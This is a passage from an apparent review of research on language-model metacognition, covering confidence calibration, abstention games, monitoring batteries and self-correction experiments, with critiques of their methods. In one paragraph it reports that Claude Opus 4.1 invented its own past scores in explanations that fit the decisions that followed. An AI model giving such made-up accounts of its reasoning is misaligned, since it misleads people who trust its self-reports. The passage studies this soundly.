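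This measure is difficult to apply to language models, as a study by Cacioli shows. The study used token probabilities as confidence and covered 224,000 answers from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested on 8,000 factual questions at seven sampling temperatures. In the first version of the paper, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in opposite order. Mistral had the highest AUROC (0.861) and the lowest M-ratio (0.852), while Gemma-2 had the lowest AUROC (0.752) and tied for the highest M-ratio (1.048). Liu and colleagues cite this reversal in their survey as a reason to report both measures.

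Cacioli has since withdrawn it. The M-ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, and an open question such as "Who painted this?" doesn't have one. The first version instead defined $d'$ as how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. But that is already metacognitive sensitivity, so the ratio compared two summaries of the same signal and reflected little of the model's skill at the task.

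The revised version instead measures how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness the confidence score removes. This measure ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC.

A second correction concerned scoring. An intermediate version reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Most of that effect came from an automatic scorer that penalized the wordiest model. When a scorer marks a right answer as wrong, justified high confidence looks like a mistake, and the model's sensitivity appears lower than it is. The new scorer is better, but a further human check found that 18.4 percent of the answers it still rejected were right.

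The practical result held after both corrections. If a system keeps only the half of its answers with the highest token probabilities, Llama-3-Instruct's accuracy rises from 58.4 to 82.8 percent and Gemma-2's from 62.7 to 80.1 percent. Gemma-2 is more accurate overall, but a system that can abstain would do slightly better with Llama-3-Instruct. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. The models are small by current standards, and Cacioli leaves open whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

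### Favorite numbers

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) examined stated confidence in six larger models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. For each model, three numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of the reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68 percent of questions and was right on 79 percent of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85 percent of those questions.

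When Dai and Wang changed the scale, the models' reports didn't adjust as real estimates should. On a scale from 60 to 100, the reports clustered even closer to the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, which has few round numbers, at least 58 percent of each model's reports were still multiples of five, and one model gave numbers clearly outside the range 21 percent of the time. This suggests that habits about numbers partly determine the reports, so the clustering may not just reflect a model that is equally sure of most answers.

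The reports were still informative, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar accuracy (81 and 78 percent) but AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.79, so they differed much more in sensitivity than in accuracy. Clustering harms ECE more, because most of its bins are empty or nearly empty, and a small change to the bins can move many answers from one to another.

Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20, which gave every model a higher M-ratio than a scale from 0 to 100. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The advantage persisted when they varied the prompt and the sampling temperature for a subset of the models. But their measure is doubtful, because their formulas define both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ as the difference between the $z$-scores of high confidence on right answers and on wrong ones, changing only the cutoff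 for "high". Cacioli's reason for dropping the M-ratio therefore seems to apply here too. The results may also depend on where a model's most common ratings fall relative to the cutoffs. GPT-5.2's most common rating, 95, equals one of the two cutoffs that Dai and Wang used.

This also undermines a comparison in the survey by Liu and colleagues. They compare M-ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities with 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. The lower range comes from Dai and Wang. They credit the higher range to a different study, but the figures match those in the withdrawn version of Cacioli's paper. The two ranges come from different models and questions, and neither appears to be an M-ratio in the psychologists' sense. Token probabilities may well be the better signal, as Steyvers and Peters conclude, but the gap between these ranges is not evidence for that.

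### Size, later training and long reasoning

Larger models generally do better on these measures. In Dai and Wang's data, the AUROC was 0.82 for the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and 0.74 for the one with 30 billion. The larger model was also more accurate (79 percent against 68), which could explain some of the difference in AUROC. Liu and colleagues caution that the evidence on size comes mostly from models below 9 billion parameters and from commercial models of unknown size. The trend also may not be universal. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) scored models' choices to keep or withdraw an answer and found that sensitivity fell with size in one model family, rose in another and stayed flat in a third.

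The effect of later training is less clear. Cacioli's signal-detection study tested Llama-3 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 26.3 points for the raw model and 24.4 for the assistant, a small difference. On Cacioli's measure of how informative confidence is, the assistant scored much lower than the raw model on science (0.140 against 0.256) but higher on sports (0.350 against 0.269). These results come from one pair of small models, so they can't establish a general rule.

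Another problem with stated confidence is that it also reflects the style models learn in later training. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models avoid expressing uncertainty partly because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound sure. The resulting reports can be inconsistent, as in the debates Liu and colleagues describe, where both models report high confidence that they will win. However, Steyvers and Peters also cite work in which people and models showed similar overconfidence and similar sensitivity on the same tasks.

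*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on 17 models from five series. According to the survey, long reasoning improved performance but lowered metacognitive sensitivity, or how well the models judged their own answers, even though it gave them a long record of their work to inspect. Small models that had learned from the reasoning of larger ones also became less sensitive, and in some families the smallest reasoning models judged their answers better than the larger ones did.

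Sha and colleagues attribute this to the number of intermediate steps, which help the model solve the problem but make the result harder to assess. Another explanation is that long reasoning fixes the errors that are easiest to detect and leaves the harder ones, as with the stronger models in Song and colleagues' test. All the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the result may not extend to factual questions or programming.

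It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, note that a model may have or lack a fact before it answers, but whether it can solve a reasoning problem may become clear only during the attempt. Low confidence before the attempt can therefore be reasonable even if the final answer is right. A confidence report after the attempt measures something else, because the model's context now includes its own argument for the answer.

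### Whether the model uses the signal

A high AUROC shows that a signal contains information about correctness, not that the model uses it. In Cacioli's study, software computed the token score after the model had finished answering, so the score itself couldn't have influenced the answer. Cacioli acknowledges this and uses a deliberately modest definition of monitoring, which requires only that an internal signal distinguish right answers from wrong ones. By that definition, a spam filter counts as monitoring itself if its mistakes tend to have borderline scores. Ji and colleagues are stricter, requiring that the signal be available for later use. Steyvers and Peters doubt that a language model forms a separate assessment of its own answer unless a prompt asks for one.

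A stated confidence number is at least in the text, but it often comes last, where it can't influence the rest of the response. Finding out whether the number affects what the model does requires an intervention, like deleting the warning sentence in the pencil example, or a test in which the model has to choose whether to answer.

An accurate confidence score may also contain no information about the model's own processing. Questions about obscure villages are harder than questions about capital cities, and a model could report lower confidence on the villages based on the wording alone. A second model that sees only the question and the answer might predict the first model's mistakes just as well. Comparing the two predictions would show whether the first model has any advantage in judging itself. Steyvers and Peters cite one study in which models predicted their own behavior better than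 other models did, which some researchers take as a sign of privileged access. That study looked at behavior more broadly than whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't show whether confidence reports rely on such access.

Confidence reports also combine monitoring and evaluation in one number. Suppose a model's samples for the multiplication in the pencil problem split evenly between 398 and 408, but the model reports 95 percent confidence. Perhaps no process in the network detected the split, which would be a failure of monitoring. Perhaps one did, but the model wrongly treated the split as unimportant, which would be a failure of evaluation. Or perhaps the model tends to report 95 percent whatever the problem. The report is the same in all three cases, and neither ECE nor AUROC can distinguish them.

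Comparing a model's stated confidence with its own uncertainty is closer to a test of monitoring than comparing it with accuracy, because uncertainty is a state of the model itself. Liu and colleagues call a match between stated confidence and uncertainty faithful calibration. A model that gives the same false answer in ten samples out of ten and states 100 percent confidence is perfectly faithful, though badly calibrated. Frontier models, both open and commercial, largely fail this test. Specialized prompts generally don't fix the problem, although a system prompt telling the model that it has good metacognition did help. A failure could also come from how the model puts its uncertainty into words or numbers.

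*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests monitoring separately from two other metacognitive functions. It gives a model reasoning problems that mix useful and useless conditions, and tests whether the model can track and describe its own reasoning. In principle, a model could correctly report which conditions it had relied on without assessing whether its answer was right. It might also identify those conditions by rereading its own text, which would show that it can interpret a written solution but not that it tracked its reasoning while producing it.

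## Choice tests: does a model act on what it knows?

A model could report its confidence accurately and still ignore it when deciding whether to answer. Animal researchers infer confidence from choices, because a rat can't report it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adapts one of these rodent experiments for language models. In the original, the animal smells a mixture of odors and goes left or right depending on which one dominates. It can then wait for a reward, which comes after a variable delay, or leave and start a new trial. If it leaves more often after wrong choices than after right ones, some signal in the animal distinguishes the two and affects whether it waits.

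For language models, this design tests the link from monitoring to control without relying on what a model writes about itself. But a sensible choice doesn't prove that monitoring took place. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) recalls that critics of the animal research offered "first-order" explanations, in which the animal responds to the task and not to its own uncertainty. For example, it may have learned that nearly even mixtures rarely earn a reward. The dispute progressed only when neural evidence agreed with the behavior. The same doubt applies to language models, since a model can decline a question or report low confidence merely because the question looks hard.

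### Answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, built two games on this idea and ran them on 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. The questions came from GPQA (difficult science problems) and SimpleQA (obscure factual questions), each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Each model first answered all the questions in an ordinary test, to record which ones it could get right.

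In the Delegate Game, the model has a fictitious teammate. The model sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers and which ones the teammate got right, but not the teammate's answers. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, with the aim of maximizing the team's score. A model that can use a signal of its own confidence should answer the questions it would get right and delegate the rest.

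Ackerman measured this with a partial correlation between whether the model had been right in the ordinary test and whether it chose to answer in the game. This shows how closely the two go together after accounting for cues that make a question look hard, such as its topic, its length and the proportion of characters that aren't letters. For some models, the analysis also accounts for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

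Many models had a positive correlation, but the highest was only 0.3 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Few models showed the effect on all four question sets, and newer models generally did better. The measure is a harsh one, since even a model that followed its confidence perfectly would score poorly if that confidence was a bad guide to correctness. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with the entropy of the model's answer in the ordinary test:

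$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to option $i$. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. The correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Such a correlation could arise mechanically, without any monitoring. Suppose the model replies with one letter, either A to D for an answer or T for the teammate. If it is sure of B, B gets most of the probability. If the probability is split among the four answers, T can be the most likely letter simply because none of them gets much. Ackerman checked this by having some of the models first output only a decision to answer or delegate, and showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained. Since the reply contains no reasoning, the signal behind the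 decision must be inside the network.

That signal had little practical value. Delegating at random gives a team score between the two players' own scores, so the team can beat both players only if the model delegates the right questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its better player alone.

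Part of the problem was bias. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned toward answering. Models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30 percent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation marked questions the model was comparatively good at. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them.

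Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices when the prompt allowed it. It tracked the teammate's record fairly well but made up its own score, giving itself 11 right out of 50 in one explanation and 32 in another. Ackerman observes that the invented scores seemed to fit whatever decision followed. Explanations based on invented scores can't have been reports of monitoring, even though they read like them.

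### Avoiding an answer it can't see

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Researchers give the model a question from the ordinary test, tell it that its earlier answer was wrong (which may be untrue), and instruct it to choose a different one. The model doesn't see its earlier answer, so to succeed it has to work out which answer it would have given and choose another.

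Small changes in a prompt can change an answer by themselves, so a control version says instead that the earlier response was lost in transmission. If a model changes its answer in a fraction $n$ of control cases and a fraction $g$ of game cases, its score is

$$\frac{g-n}{1-n}$$

A model that changes 20 percent of its answers in the control and 50 percent in the game scores 0.375. A score of 1 would mean the model always avoided its earlier answer in the game. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

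A model could also change its answers more often because it is guessing, picking implausible options or choosing more noisily. Ackerman tested for each of these in the multiple-choice sets. A model that guessed would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong. A model that picked implausible options wouldn't favor the option it had ranked second, and added noise would raise entropy. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the tests on both question sets. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 also changed their answers, but with higher entropy, so added noise could explain the changes.

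Every model was more likely to change an answer it had been unsure of. This is odd if the models anticipate their answers, because a confident answer should be the easiest to anticipate and avoid. The instruction may somewhat weaken the model's preference for its top option, which changes the answer only when the second option is close behind. The model would still be controlling its output, but it would not need a separate assessment of what it believes.

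### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery puts the choice after the answer. It gave 524 items to 20 models from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The items cover six areas, including learning made-up words, judging social situations and comparing magnitudes. After each answer, the model says whether it keeps or withdraws the answer and whether it would bet that the answer is right. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

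$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right})$$

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones has a delta of +40 points. A model that keeps all its answers, or withdraws them all, has a delta of 0. Cacioli distinguishes three profiles, which together cover 14 of the models' overall results.

| Profile | Rule | Models | Example |
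|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, delta −1.0 |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | 1 | DeepSeek R1, withdraws 91–99% on each of the first five tasks |
| Selective sensitivity | Delta of at least +15 points | 8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, delta +39.4 |

Cacioli describes blanket confidence as "monitoring without control", but a model with no signal would behave the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had a usable signal that didn't affect whether it kept an answer. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well in Dai and Wang's study (AUROC 0.79), though that study used different questions from Cacioli's. The choice to keep or withdraw an answer also carries no stated penalty, so a model has little reason to withdraw anything.

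The figures for individual models are uncertain. Each model answered each item only once, and moving the cutoffs by five points changes the classification of 9 or 10 of the 20 models. Accurate models also give few wrong answers from which to compute a delta. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +93.0 on the magnitude task, but its accuracy of 97.7 percent on 88 items means it got only two wrong. That score is consistent with withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its delta would have been +43. Its delta averages +26 on the other four tasks, assuming that the overall figure weights all five equally.

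Cacioli also reports that the accuracy and sensitivity rankings are "largely inverted", but the correlation between the two measures across the models is +0.16, which suggests almost no relation. The paper cites the reversed rankings from the signal-detection study as support, but Cacioli has since withdrawn that study.

In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) reanalysed the same data to test which models' choices contain any information about individual answers. The method comes from personality tests, where psychologists discard a questionnaire if the person agreed with everything. Four models failed: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and a reasoning version of Qwen 80B. Among the other 16, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged 0.18, which is positive but weak, like the result of the Delegate Game.

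DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, even though it scored 100 percent on four of the tasks. For 37 percent of its correct answers, it both withdrew the answer and bet that it was correct. Cacioli suggests that long reasoning raises enough doubts to make the model withdraw answers as a rule. But the Qwen reasoning model kept almost all its answers, so long reasoning alone can't explain R1's behavior. R1's result is extreme and comes from single runs, so it could also reflect how the software read R1's replies.

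### When answering directly is the best policy

In the battery's sixth task, the model chooses how to respond before it answers. It can answer directly for 1 point if it is right, take a hint and earn 0.5, or decline and earn 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6 percent of the items directly, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor but do not regulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 took a hint on 13.9 percent of the items, and Cacioli classifies it as doing both.

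The payoffs suggest another reading. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, a direct answer earns $p$ on average. A hint earns at most 0.5, even if it guarantees a right answer. Answering directly is therefore better whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so a model that is usually right should hardly ever ask for a hint.

Sonnet scored 0.910 on the 72 items, which fits 65 right answers out of 71 direct ones, plus one right answer with a hint. If it had known in advance which six it would get wrong, and had taken a hint that led to the right answer each time, it would have scored 0.951. The same foresight would have raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.837 to about 0.913. Both models could have gained, but only by picking out a few items on which they were less likely to be right than wrong. A score-maximizing model would behave as they did if it thought it was more likely to be right than wrong on each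 item, and the task can't distinguish that from a fixed habit of answering directly.

Haiku scored 0.803, less than Sonnet. Its hints helped only on items where it had less than a 50 percent chance of answering correctly without them, and the published results don't show whether it chose those items for hints. The evidence that DeepSeek R1 fails to act on what it knows is much stronger. It declined 98.6 percent of the items and scored 0.253, barely more than a program that always declines, although it had answered almost perfectly elsewhere.

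### Five ways of asking in MIRROR

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 models from eight laboratories, most of them open models such as Llama and Gemma, on a larger set of choices. The project is also the work of a single author. Its 5,000 questions cover eight areas, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social judgment, and the model meets each question in five separate formats, or channels:

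- In the wagering channel, the model answers and bets 1 to 10 points, which it wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong.
- In the opt-out channel, a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and skipping earns 1.
- In the difficulty channel, the model picks a hard question for +5 or −3 points or an easy one for +1 or 0.
- In the tool channel, it may call a calculator, a search engine or an expert, or flag the question for review.
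- In the natural channel, it simply answers, and software counts hedging phrases.

If a model had a stable sense of which questions it finds hard, these five signals should agree. Wang reports average rank correlations among them for eight models, ranging from −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.36 for DeepSeek R1, with most near zero. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. To maximize its expected points, a model should bet 10 whenever its chance of being right is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, so the best bet is the same at 60 percent confidence as at 95. But the low agreement also means that a result from one signal can't be used as a measure of a model's self-knowledge in general.

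Wang also asked models to predict how they would do on tasks that combine two areas. To predict this well, a model has to combine its estimates for the two areas, because a model with a 70 percent chance on each of two independent parts gets both right only 49 percent of the time. On 112 such tasks, covering every pair of areas, each model's average confidence was above 73 percent and its accuracy was below 54 percent. The models were overconfident, but the test doesn't show whether they failed to combine two good estimates or started with bad ones.

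The feedback experiment tested adaptation by giving 15 models true or false feedback on their answers in one area, then comparing their bets on related and unrelated questions. The difference was within 0.03 of zero for ten models. Wang calls this "feedback immunity", but bets are a poor way to detect change. Three models had a difference of exactly zero, as would any model that always bet the same amount. Such a model might have revised its estimate of its chances of being right without changing its bet.

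### The gap between knowing and acting

MIRROR's main experiment tests whether a model will hold back on the kinds of task it is bad at. Each task has two parts from different areas. An area counts as weak for a model if its accuracy there in the earlier test was below its own median. The confident failure rate is the fraction of weak-area parts that the model attempted without help and got wrong. Wang compared four conditions.

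| Condition | What changes | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model gets no information about itself | 0.600 |
| 2 | The prompt includes the model's own scores by area | 0.605 |
| 3 | The prompt adds an instruction to act on those scores | 0.514 |
| 4 | An external router enforces limits based on the scores | 0.143 |

Conditions 2 and 3 put the self-knowledge into the text and leave control to the model, while in condition 4 the harness takes control. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, not monitoring, and that only the external constraint works. The table doesn't quite support the second claim, because the instruction in condition 3 lowered the rate by about 15 percent from condition 2, a statistically significant change.

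Part of the large fall in condition 4 comes from how the rate is measured, because parts that the model delegates or declines never count as failures, even if the person or tool that receives them gets them wrong. A router that sent away every weak-area part would bring the rate to zero without improving any answers. The paper simulates such a router, and it appears to beat methods that rely on the model's confidence.

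The share of all parts that end up right is a fairer test. Working alone, the models got about 37 percent right. The router sent half of the parts elsewhere. With a recipient that was right 50 percent of the time, roughly the rate Wang observed in a separate set of cases, the total rose to about 47 percent. Sending away a random half would have given nearly 44 percent, because the recipient was right more often than the models. The router's information about weak areas therefore added about four points.

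The same simulation gives reason to doubt that control is the bottleneck. In it, a router sent away the 48.4 percent of parts on which the model was least confident, which cut confident failures by 49.8 percent. Sending away the same share at random would have cut them by about 48.4 percent, so the confidence signal contained almost no information about which parts in weak areas would go wrong. That looks like a failure of monitoring, at least for the confidence measure in the simulation.

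The evidence that the models know their weaknesses is also thin. Wang relies on a "MIRROR gap", defined as the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when betting and when answering normally. The gap is positive for every model, which Wang reads as overconfidence. But an absolute difference can't be negative, and the gap is also positive when a model answers better while betting, which doesn't show overconfidence.

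The paper's numbers are also inconsistent in places. It gives the range of failure rates in condition 1 as 0.387 to 0.937, but its main table lists 1.000 for DeepSeek V3, and the table's values average 0.655 rather than the reported 0.600. It gives the overall reduction as 76 percent in most places but 62 percent in one. Failed calls to the models removed 28 percent of the parts in this experiment, and counting missing cases as errors shrinks the reduction to about 55 percent. The order of the four conditions is probably more reliable than the sizes of the differences between them.

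### Does confidence drive abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, to answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They then asked the same questions again, adding a fifth option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

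Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, its effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, topic or the ease of finding relevant material by search. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 percent, although nobody had given it a threshold. Abstention became gradually less likely as confidence rose, with a 10-point increase in confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

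But the benefit was modest. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 percent, compared with 63.7 percent on all of them. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than its abstentions did, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, answering only the 43 percent of questions it was most confident about should have given an accuracy of around 94 percent. This is better evidence of a gap between knowing and acting than MIRROR provides, because GPT-4o's confidence was shown to be informative and its choices used only part of that information.

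Kumaran and colleagues then changed the signal directly. They averaged Gemma's activations separately over high-confidence and low-confidence questions, took the difference, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations on new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5 percent of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0 percent of the time with the strongest push toward high confidence.

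This shows that something in those activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence in the ordinary sense. The researchers chose the questions by ranking them on the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The difference in activations could therefore partly represent a tendency to answer rather than abstain, and adding it would reduce abstention almost by construction. Ackerman's mechanical explanation could also apply, because the option to abstain competed with the four answers for the same token. When Gemma answered only a third of the questions, its accuracy was 59.2 percent, not far above the 53.7 percent it reached when it answered 93 percent of them.

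In a separate prompt, the models rated their confidence in their first-round answers. These ratings predicted abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the token probabilities, which is harder to explain by competition between tokens. However, the ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the token probabilities did. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports a similar result. A model's reports and choices may thus agree with each other better than either agrees with the facts, for instance because both reflect how cautious the model is about a type of question.

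The team also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of the questions, so the results cover only models that abstain more often.

A model that acts on its confidence should also abstain more often when wrong answers carry a higher penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied that penalty from 0.1 to 100. If a right answer earns 1 point, the confidence needed to answer should rise from 9 to 99 percent over that range. The models hardly changed how often they abstained, and at high penalties they lost far more than they would have if software had applied the right threshold to their stated confidence.

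When Kumaran and colleagues put the threshold itself in the prompt, telling models to answer only if they were more than, say, 70 percent confident, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose. Gemma almost ignored the original wording, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100 percent. The two studies used different prompts and questions, but together they suggest that models can follow a stated cutoff more readily than they can derive one from a penalty. A harness could easily calculate the cutoff from the penalty and put it in the prompt.

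## Experiments with repeated checking, planted errors and injected doubt

A model that abstains avoids giving a wrong answer but doesn't produce a right one. To correct an answer, a system has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and repair it. If a model reviews its work and the answer stays wrong, any of the three could have failed. To study them separately, researchers supply part of the process themselves. They tell the model where the error is, plant an error at a known place, or write a doubt into the model's text.

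### Asking a model to check again

In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model writes an answer, criticizes it, and revises it in response to the criticism. The harness only supplies the prompts, so the model does the evaluation in the text it writes. On CommonGen-Hard, a writing task that constrains what the text must contain, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced that gain to the revision prompt, which told the model more about the task than the first prompt did. When they wrote a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

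Their main experiments tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which the model reviews its answer with no outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

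| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction under this arrangement. But it uses the key, not the model, to evaluate answers, and right answers are never revised. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that picked at random among the untried options would have raised accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 percent in two rounds, almost as high as GPT-3.5 did.

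Without the key, a review can spoil right answers. If it fixes a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $s$ of the right ones, an accuracy of $m$ changes by

$$(1-m)f - ms$$

This is positive only if $f/s$ exceeds $m/(1-m)$, which is about 21 at GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5 percent in mathematics. A review that spoiled 1 percent of the right answers would have to fix more than 21 percent of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its smaller drops represent only a few questions, but no model in the study ended with a score above its first on any test.

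Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suspect that asking for a review pushes a model away from a good answer. Even with a neutral prompt, which said the answer might be right or wrong, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5 to 88.0 percent after one review. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues likewise found no study showing that prompted models could correct themselves from their own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to it.

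### Being told where the error is

A model's review of its own work can fail because the model misses the error or because it finds the error but can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two steps separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought by Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first wrong step in each chain, if there was one. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the first error or correctly reported that there was none in only 52.9 percent of cases. Asking about each step separately helped the models find errors but also led them to report more errors in chains that had none.

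In a test of repair, software cut PaLM 2's chain of reasoning just before the marked step. The model rewrote that step until it differed from the original, with a limit of eight tries, and then finished the chain. This corrected 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Cutting at a random step instead corrected 5 to 22 percent, so the location of the cut mattered.

PaLM 2 repaired its answers only in a limited sense, because it was never told that it had made a mistake. The software removed the faulty step and ruled out an identical one, so it did most of the control, and more than half of the wrong answers still stayed wrong. Up to 11 percent of the answers that had been right despite a faulty step became wrong after rewriting. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on the object-tracking puzzle, the procedure would raise an accuracy of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but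 lower an accuracy of 99 percent to 92.8 percent.

They also simulated imperfect detectors and found that, for most of the puzzles, correction did more good than harm once the detector located errors correctly about 60 to 70 percent of the time. A small model that they trained to find mistakes was correct only 6 to 38 percent of the time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to find the first error in a mathematics solution, even when given the correct solution.

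### The same error in two places

In these tests, models mostly read finished work as a separate task. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked what happens when the error is in the text that the model is still writing. To the question of what 1 + 1 is, for example, Tsui added the sentence "The answer is 3." In one condition the sentence was part of the user's message, and the model replied to it. In the other it was the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

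$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

On school mathematics problems, models without reasoning training reached the right answer 88 percent of the time when the error was the user's and 18 percent when it was their own. This relative drop of about 79 percent is their blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 such models and three problem sets. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. This suggests that the models were often able to fix the planted error and failed to do so because of poor control.

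As Tsui acknowledges, however, this comparison can't separate the role under which the text appears from its position in the conversation. When the error is in a user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch without detecting the mistake. When the model's own reply already reads "The answer is 3.", the answer is complete, and the most likely next token is the one that ends the reply.

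Planted errors are also easier to correct than natural ones. Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of the time. Tsui interprets this as the minimum share of their own errors that the models knew enough to catch. The true share may be even lower, since a fresh attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. A lack of knowledge could therefore explain most of the models' failures to correct their own errors.

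Researchers disagree about why "Wait" helps. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues that the word is incidental and that the role carrying the text matters, because a model can revise the content of its reasoning but doesn't treat that reasoning as an object to comment on. Tsui's measurements suggest two separate routes to correction. Shifting Llama 3.1's activations from their state for its own text toward their state for a user's text raised its corrections on school mathematics from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. Adding "Wait" also raised corrections substantially, but it hardly moved the activations in that direction.

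### Planted errors in reasoning models

Tsui found that the blind spot is small in reasoning models and sometimes negative. On school mathematics, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning recovered from 91.6 percent of errors in its own text and 88.9 percent of errors in the user's. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without a long chain of thought, recovered from 84.3 percent of its own errors with the chain of thought and 11.7 percent without it. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without a chain of thought to 86.8 percent. Tsui attributes much of the difference to training texts that contain many corrections.

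Reasoning training may not be necessary for correcting errors, however. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered steps in the chains of thought of a range of open models and found robust correction, including in models not trained for long reasoning. The models sometimes acknowledged the error and sometimes just continued with the right value. Part of the disagreement may come from where the error is planted. Tsui's simplest test plants a finished answer, while an error in mid-reasoning leaves the model more text to write and more chances to recover.

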